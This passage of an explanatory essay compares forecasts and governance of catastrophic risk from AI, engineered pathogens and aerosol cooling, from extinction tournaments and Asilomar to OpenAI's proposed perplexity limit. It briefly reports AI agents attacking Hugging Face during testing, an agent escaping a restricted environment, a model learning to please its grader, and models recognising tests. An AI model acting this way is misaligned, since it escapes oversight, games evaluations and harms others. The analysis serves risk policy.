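Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2014 chapter on existential risk, published his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They cover a slightly longer period than the tournament's and a broader outcome, since an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. They are also one philosopher's considered judgement, whereas the tournament's figures are medians.

| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
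|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

AI ranks first in every column, but the order of the other risks varies. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord considered engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The rows in the middle column are harder to compare because each comes from a different group of specialists (29 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens). Williams notes that biology came last when the organisers treated all the experts as a single group.

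For catastrophes that humanity might survive, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause, with a 4 percent chance by 2100. They put the chance at 2.13 percent for AI and 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent, and nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear one at 8 percent.

The ratio of the extinction figure to the catastrophe figure roughly shows why AI moves up the list. For superforecasters, that ratio is 18 percent for AI, but only 2 percent for nuclear weapons and about 1 percent for engineered pathogens. They thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the others to leave almost nobody alive. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested this could be because an AI might deliberately hunt down survivors. AI's high rank therefore depends on a kind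 of loss of control that nobody has yet observed.

Neither source estimates the risk from aerosol cooling. Among human-caused dangers, the tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction only for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Participants also forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, which is a form of climate intervention, but not the risk of doing so. Ord put the risk from climate change at about 0.1 percent and gave no separate figure for attempts to counteract it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, summarises Ord's view of the direct extinction risk from climate change as very low. The missing estimates do not imply that climate intervention carries no risk, so these forecasts cannot show how its risk compares with those from AI and biotechnology.

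Other analysts dispute Ord's figure for pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worked on the geoengineering case study in the 2014 report, contrasts it with a 2017 paper that called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, though possible. The essay series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that estimates between 1 and 3.3 percent are somewhat too high, and that the people who give them seldom explain exactly what the threat is. The dispute over publishing the flu experiments showed that those people have a reason to be vague, but without the details readers cannot check their argument.

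### Why months of argument changed few minds

The experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about risks with historical precedents, and their large disagreements were about unprecedented events. The historical frequency of natural epidemics that killed at least 1 percent of humanity suggests a 20 percent chance of another by 2100. Because medicine has improved, the experts lowered that estimate to 8 percent and the superforecasters to 4 percent. The two groups also agreed closely about global warming.

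Nuclear weapons fall in between, since people have used them in war but never on a scale that would count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some participants started from a historical rate of zero and others from one or two uses in 77 years, a choice that could change the estimate tenfold. Participants also disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter would be. That disagreement probably explains why the superforecasters' and nuclear experts' estimates differed by only a factor of two for catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction.

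On AI, the sceptics argued that killing millions of people in remote places would be very hard, and that an AI would gain little by doing it. They expected people to refuse to give AI control over critical systems. The more worried participants replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Neither side could point to a past case that would settle the disagreement.

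The format didn't help. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the teams should have concentrated on a few central disagreements instead of spreading their efforts over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then having to relearn almost everything about the question from notes.

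Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation. If participants had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have moved closer together. The organisers suspected that participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially when the outcome wouldn't be known soon enough to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

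Participants' general outlook may also have affected their estimates. Those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, although the evidence about each risk is different. The institute contacted some participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them kept their original views.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI progress

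By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent.

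On carbon removal, by contrast, climate experts made a larger error than superforecasters. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

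More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

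Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40 percent predicted, 40.7 percent achieved) and fairly close on two tests of programming and computer use. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored about 20 percentage points higher than forecast. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

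Forecasters have started to raise their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that began with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and it puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts.

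The same survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person takes, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

### Why faster progress does not settle how dangerous AI is

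A forecast of catastrophe from advanced AI combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Todd's evidence concerns the first. People who were too slow to expect AI's mathematical results might still be right that AI will not kill anyone, even if people who foresaw those results disagree.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it. Doubts about progress explain some of the gap between the groups, but most of it comes from disagreement about what AGI would do.

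The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow and AI remained a capable assistant. The estimate rose to 10 percent if AI matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

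Combining these figures shows how an error about the pace of progress affects a forecast of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow and rapid scenarios were the only two possibilities. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the risk of catastrophe at 3.6 percent (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). Tripling that chance to 60 percent would raise their estimate of the risk to 6.8 percent, slightly less than double.

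The new forecasts also don't show that experts have become more worried since 2022. The tournament's AI experts gave 12 percent that year without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. The two groups contain different people, and the newer one answered just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The short-term record doesn't show whose fears are justified either, because tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters still consider serious harm from AI likely. In the 2026 survey they gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 percent for experts. But they doubt that the harm would grow to kill a tenth of humanity or more.

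### The case for putting biotechnology first

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) reverses the usual ranking of these risks. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, separates a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories or even words. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than people at almost everything, would be harmless if it had no connection to the outside. If dangerous peripheral systems already exist, people can use them too, and sooner.

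Sotos expresses this in a formula. Suppose N people know how to end civilisation with a pathogen, and each has an independent probability P of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is

T = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 such people and a one-in-a-million chance each, T is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of them raises N to 3,001 and shortens T by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, adding it shortens T by less than seven hours. If people already had a 99 percent chance of destroying civilisation, AI could add at most 1 percentage point to that risk.

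The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the AI resembles one of these biologists. Sotos also considers a malevolent superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 such biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 in the formula cuts T from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 capable biologists is nearer and more probable than such an AI, but this is a forecast that the formula doesn't support. Nobody has shown that even one person, let alone 3,000, can end civilisation with a pathogen.

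Sotos's ranking also depends partly on which risks count as biotechnology. Sotos expected the danger in biology to come largely from "savant" software, programs that far exceed people in one or a few subjects, and counted that danger as biotechnology. RAND's researchers would describe much of it as AI multiplying a biological risk. Since 2021, general-purpose models have also become good at biology, as the trials with novices and scientists showed, so the software that Sotos feared is increasingly the same software that might escape control.

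The practical advice is stronger than the ranking. Like Vermeer's proposals, limits on dangerous laboratory equipment would help protect against any attacker, human or AI. Even a very clever AI would take time to obtain any physical materials it needed.

### Counting one pandemic twice

Forecasters can count an engineered pandemic that AI made possible as either an AI risk or a biotechnology risk. The following numbers are invented to show what difference this makes. They cover one century and assume that at most one of the three events happens.

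| Event (illustrative) | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe without a pathogen | 2% |
| People cause an engineered pandemic that was possible only with AI | 2% |
| People cause an engineered pandemic without AI | 1% |

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a catastrophe involving AI, an engineered pandemic or both is 5 percent. An AI specialist who counts every catastrophe involving AI arrives at 4 percent, and a biologist who counts every engineered pandemic arrives at 3 percent. Both are right, but adding their figures gives 7 percent because it counts the 2 percent chance of an engineered pandemic involving AI twice.

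Treating the two headings as independent gives 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or 6.9 percent, which is barely lower than the 7 percent from adding them. The correct method subtracts the overlap, giving 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 percent.

The ranking also changes, even though the underlying risks are the same. Counting the shared pandemic only under AI puts AI ahead by 4 percent to 1, while counting it only under biotechnology puts biotechnology ahead by 3 percent to 2. The experts in the 2026 survey faced this problem when they attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid progress. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the other dangers as largely separate from AI.

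Even when no event is counted twice, risks can overlap because one cause may set off several disasters. Ord puts the risk at 10 percent for AI and 3.3 percent for engineered pathogens. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 13.3 percent if the two never happen together, 13 percent if they are independent, and 10 percent if the pathogen catastrophe happens only in worlds that also have an AI catastrophe. If a great-power war could lead states both to release pathogens and to deploy unsafe AI, the two catastrophes would be more likely to happen together. With the same figures for each risk, that would bring the total closer to 10 percent, although the danger would be far higher in worlds where the war happened.

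Aerosol cooling would be especially hard to add to such a list, because a nuclear war that stopped the flights would count under both nuclear weapons and climate intervention. A forecaster would need to estimate how many more people the termination shock would kill, or how often it would cause extinction after a war that humanity would otherwise have survived.

The tournament asked separately about the risk from all causes together, so there was no need to add up the individual risks. But the superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent they gave for all causes. They may have had unlisted dangers in mind or found it hard to keep such small probabilities consistent. Medians for separate risks also need not add up to the median for the total.

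### What the numbers can support

The forecasts do not establish even the order of magnitude of the extinction risk from AI or pathogens. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of eight for AI and a hundred for engineered pathogens, and Ord's figure for pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters'. Wording also affected the answers in a public survey that accompanied the tournament, where people gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought specialists would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

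Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit existential risk badly, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Forecasts also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage.

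The rank order is a little more reliable, at least at the top. People who disagreed about almost everything else ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. This is reasonable evidence of what informed people believe, but weaker evidence of the actual risk, since nobody has seen such an event. The forecasts do not support a firm order for engineered pathogens and nuclear war, and they do not rank climate intervention.

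People can make some decisions without agreeing on a probability. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk differed widely. But when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention, they gave the most to reducing the risk from nuclear weapons.

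## Three Asilomar meetings and the rules that followed

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on precautions for experiments whose risks nobody could yet estimate. Climate scientists met there in 2010 and AI researchers in 2017, hoping to repeat the biologists' success. Only the first meeting led directly to rules that laboratories had to follow.

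### Recombinant DNA in 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes one as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other as working with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists objected but everyone observed the halt.

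Seven months later, about 150 people came to Asilomar to decide whether to end the moratorium. Most were leading molecular biologists, joined by a few lawyers, physicians and officials, and Berg recalls that more than a tenth were from the news media. Despite some loud opposition, the group concluded that most of the work should resume under strict conditions.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and host organisms that could grow only in the laboratory. The scientists put off a few experiments, including some that used DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change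 as knowledge improved.

The statement was a non-binding request for scientists to follow its proposals until their countries wrote their own codes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the proposals into official guidelines. Every institution that takes NIH money must comply, and companies without such money have complied voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

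The danger proved smaller than many had feared, and the NIH relaxed many of its rules. Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause a promising line of work and then resume it without giving up too much, but it provides little evidence of how well such rules would contain something as dangerous as people had feared.

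### Climate intervention in 2010

About 200 scientists attended the climate meeting in March 2010, according to Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010). In their closing statement, the organisers called research into geoengineering "indispensable" but said that scientists should do it with "humility". They left governments and the public to decide together which methods were acceptable. A press release from the meeting's sponsor, Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, invited participants to sign the statement.

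The full report followed later that year. Its five principles were that researchers should aim for the collective benefit, make clear who was responsible and liable, work openly, have their results assessed repeatedly, and involve the public. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) notes that transparency was a recurring theme of these principles. They resembled the Oxford Principles, which British academics had drafted the year before and a UK parliamentary committee had endorsed.

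No funder or regulator made the climate report's principles binding the way the NIH had for recombinant DNA. The principles were also much harder to apply than a list of laboratory precautions. A biologist can check whether a room has an air lock, but the report did not specify how many people must consent to an experiment, or which people. Objections from local communities later stopped outdoor experiments that followed much of its advice.

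### AI in 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, invited more than 100 people to Asilomar in January 2017. They included AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and technology executives, among them Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, which left 23.

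Several of the principles dealt with issues that people would argue about in 2026. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. Another was that systems able to improve or copy themselves should be under strict control. A third was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts did not agree on any. Thousands of people later signed the list, and California's legislature endorsed it in 2018 in a resolution that created no legal duties.

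The principles did not describe how to run a laboratory or when to stop an experiment, so nobody could easily show that a company had broken them. In March 2023 the institute quoted them in an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. By then most of the money for such systems came from the companies that hoped to sell them, and no public body could make safety a condition of funding as the NIH had done.

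### Who should set the terms

Critics of the 1975 meeting object that scientists defined the problem to suit themselves. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with the safety of the new tools, "the means, not the ends". The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Berg replied that those possibilities were distant, while the scientists had to decide at once whether planned experiments were safe.

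This is a reasonable defence of a three-day agenda, but it doesn't explain why the people making the decision should have been mostly scientists. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is scientists' habit of regulating themselves, more than any particular rule. Berg considered it a success that the United States avoided restrictive national laws, but a critic could cite this as evidence that scientists had kept elected politicians out. Local politicians did intervene in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined it. The panel allowed it to continue with extra safeguards.

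The objection is stronger for AI because some people at the 2017 meeting led companies that stood to profit from the technology. Biologists in 1975 also wanted to continue their work, but few expected it to make them rich soon.

The organisers of a fiftieth anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to include more people. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents, including artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations. Even so, civil society groups issued an open statement disputing the meeting's right to propose policy, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

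The 2025 meeting led to 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a single conclusion. Each needed the support of only 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people. One condemned biological weapons, and another suggested tiered access to AI models for biology, based on the safety levels for laboratories, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

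Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was a weaker outcome than in 1975. The earlier scientists promised to restrain themselves, which gave the NIH a commitment it could turn into rules. People who sign an entreaty ask others to act and promise nothing themselves. A promise from those present might not have achieved much more, though, because many of the people who now build biological AI models or release engineered organisms did not attend. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria came closer to the 1975 example, because several of them gave up work they had hoped to do.

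### Rules for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the 1975 meeting, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It had 188 parties in 2025. It has no verification system, partly because a weapons programme is hard to distinguish from ordinary biology. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the convention with helping to keep the world safe, and point out that in 50 years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent.

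That record is encouraging but does not show that the parties obeyed the treaty. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention also deals with hostile purposes, so it would not prevent a well-meaning laboratory from creating a dangerous organism by mistake.

DNA screening is a more practical barrier. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer's identity. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. By September 2026, California's legislature had passed AB 1864, which would require suppliers and makers of benchtop DNA printers to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI supported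 the bill as a safeguard against biological threats that involve AI (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

Screening has gaps even where it is compulsory. A customer can look for a supplier in a country that doesn't require it, and software that compares orders with known pathogens may miss a new design. One of the 2025 entreaties therefore called for screening that can also recognise harmful molecules designed by AI.

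### Rules for altering the climate

No treaty specifically permits or forbids aerosol cooling. The 1977 convention on environmental modification, which followed US cloud seeding in Vietnam, bans hostile uses that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party. It expressly allows peaceful uses, which would probably include cooling meant to protect a country's own harvests. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could block action.

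In 2010, parties to the UN's biodiversity convention went further, asking governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks had been considered. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings. The Wilson Center's *Geoengineering for Decision Makers* calls this a moratorium, but the decision is not legally binding. The United States, perhaps the country best able to build aircraft for geoengineering, has never joined the convention and did not take part in the decision.

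In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, adopted a stricter rule, an amendment that would forbid adding iron or other nutrients to the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. The amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the parties accept it, and by 2025 fewer than ten had done so. It would not cover particles in the stratosphere. In 2019 and 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even on proposals for experts to study climate intervention, so national and state bans on experiments remain some of the clearest rules.

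### Rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how they build their models, give information to companies that use them in products, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that might cause large-scale harm must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

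The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explains how developers can meet the requirements and lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess.

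The Act sets no limit on how capable a model can be. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although companies that sign the code agree to assess risks during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, the stage the law covers least clearly.

Lehane writes that OpenAI has supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois while asking Congress for compulsory national rules. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. This would spare small companies a heavy burden, but regulators would need to revise which developers the rules cover as it became cheaper to build systems with abilities that once required a leading laboratory.

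### What someone must buy, build or fly

A rule is easier to enforce if the dangerous activity requires something rare and visible. The three fields differ greatly in this respect.

| Activity | What it requires | Who can see it | How fast the barrier is falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering a pathogen | DNA or samples, a laboratory and practical skill | DNA suppliers, but few others | Quickly for information, more slowly for skill |
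| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Hundreds of special aircraft and millions of tonnes of material a year | Other governments | Slowly |
| Training a leading AI model | A huge cluster of advanced chips and the electricity to run it | Outsiders see the buildings, but not the training | Slowly for the newest models, quickly for a given ability |
| Running a released AI model | A copy of the model and much less computing power | Hardly anyone | Quickly, as better models appear |

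Biology has few large objects to monitor, so control depends on DNA orders, funding and access to information. Limits on access to information are fragile. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data for the AI model, which learns from genetic sequences. Rice University reports that within a month of publication, a user had added such data to the model and posted the result online. Benchtop machines that print DNA could also weaken control over orders, because a laboratory that owns one no longer needs a supplier for every sequence.

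Aerosol cooling is the easiest to observe, because it would take a large fleet of aircraft. Other governments would have more trouble agreeing on a response, especially if the state responsible was powerful.

Training a leading AI model also depends on equipment that is hard to hide. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. A few companies design the most advanced chips, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print their finest patterns. Governments can restrict sales at each of these points, as the United States has done with chips for China since 2022.

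A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data. These steps would make development easier to check, but they are voluntary, so a company could stop taking them.

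Better training methods gradually weaken controls on chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, reaching the same level would take about 1/180 as much computing power (1/2^7.5). A limit on large clusters might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years, but developers with much less equipment would eventually reach it.

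Control over chips matters much less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because other people can then remove the safeguards and run the model on their own or rented computers. Lehane expects open models to approach the abilities of today's leading systems and become widely available, but OpenAI opposes using safety law to restrict open models in general. It argues that most of them do not compete with the most capable systems and that some help defenders. These views are consistent if regulators judge each model by its abilities, but they would have to do so before its release.

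### The proposal to limit AI capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text contains N tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next. The model's loss L and perplexity are

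L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^L.

Pachocki expected new transformative abilities when a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, fell to about 0.68 to 0.70. Lower figures mean better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. He also expected models to become better at recognising tests. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

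Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods and people's abilities improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They tied the first limit to whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

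OpenAI argues for a shared limit on the grounds that a cautious company otherwise falls behind. It said it had paused training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. That month, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

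Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, on the grounds that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily manipulate it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

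The limit has drawbacks because loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more useful and more dangerous by extending the second stage. Apollo Research and OpenAI saw a model learn to please its grader during this kind of training, so a badly designed limit might increase the risk of unintended goals.

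Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this loophole from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, abilities improved 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies followed the same pattern, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months under a limit (range 16 to 34 months). Ivanov doubted that the result would transfer fully, and companies that could no longer improve the first stage would probably spend more on the second.

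Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models have a total loss of 700 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this problem, but not the opportunities for manipulation.

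### Precedents from biology and climate policy

The 1974 halt is the closest precedent. Scientists stopped work before anyone had been harmed and resumed after agreeing on safeguards. Berg and colleagues even set a numerical limit, postponing certain work with harmful products if it used more than 10 litres of culture. Volume was an imperfect measure of danger, but laboratories could easily measure it, and a larger batch was plausibly riskier. Perplexity would serve a similar purpose for AI, but an inspector cannot see it by looking at the equipment.

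That halt lasted only months and affected research that nobody was yet selling. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for issues shaped by economic self-interest, as AI is. The biologists could also make their research safer by building better laboratories and breeding bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI developers do not yet have an agreed test of whether their monitoring is good enough.

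*Trust in Science* compares the 1974 letter with scientists' calls in 2015 to hold back from editing human embryos to produce children. Most scientists respected this voluntary limit, but it did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court in China later imprisoned him. A single breach could matter far more with AI if the resulting system escaped control or someone published its weights.

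In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to aim to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, but each chooses its own emission cuts and faces no penalty for missing them. A perplexity limit that every company interpreted for itself would have much the same weakness. The decision by the biodiversity convention's parties also resembles OpenAI's proposal, since it asked governments to hold back until they understood the risks. No state determined to cool the planet has tested that decision.

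The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging model. Its 2016 Kigali Amendment sets binding schedules for reducing a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Few factories make these gases, countries report how much they produce, and the treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Independent scientists can detect many violations by sampling the air. Training the most capable AI also involves few producers and scarce equipment, so governments could copy the reporting and trade rules. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for these gases, while an AI company that stopped at a capability limit would have no equally profitable product to sell instead.

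## What the three fields share and where AI differs

The table shows how well the usual reasons for grouping the three fields, and for treating AI separately, fit the cases. Writers usually describe the features down to lock-in as shared and the rest as differences. The last column covers only aerosol cooling, because removing carbon dioxide raises few of the same problems.

| Feature | General-purpose AI | Biotechnology | Aerosol cooling |
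|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that drive development | Large, and already on sale | Large, mainly in medicine and farming | Large if warming becomes severe |
| Worldwide reach | Through sales and copying | Only for organisms that spread | Always |
| Few actors able to affect everyone | A few companies now, many users if models spread | Possibly any skilled group | A few states |
| Little room for trial and error | True of a system that resists correction | True of releasing an organism that spreads | True of a large programme |
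| Lock-in | Dependence, or loss of control | No recall after release | Decades to phase out |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Generality | Very wide in a single product | Wide as a field, narrow for each product | One main use |
| Speed of change | Months | Years | A decade or more |
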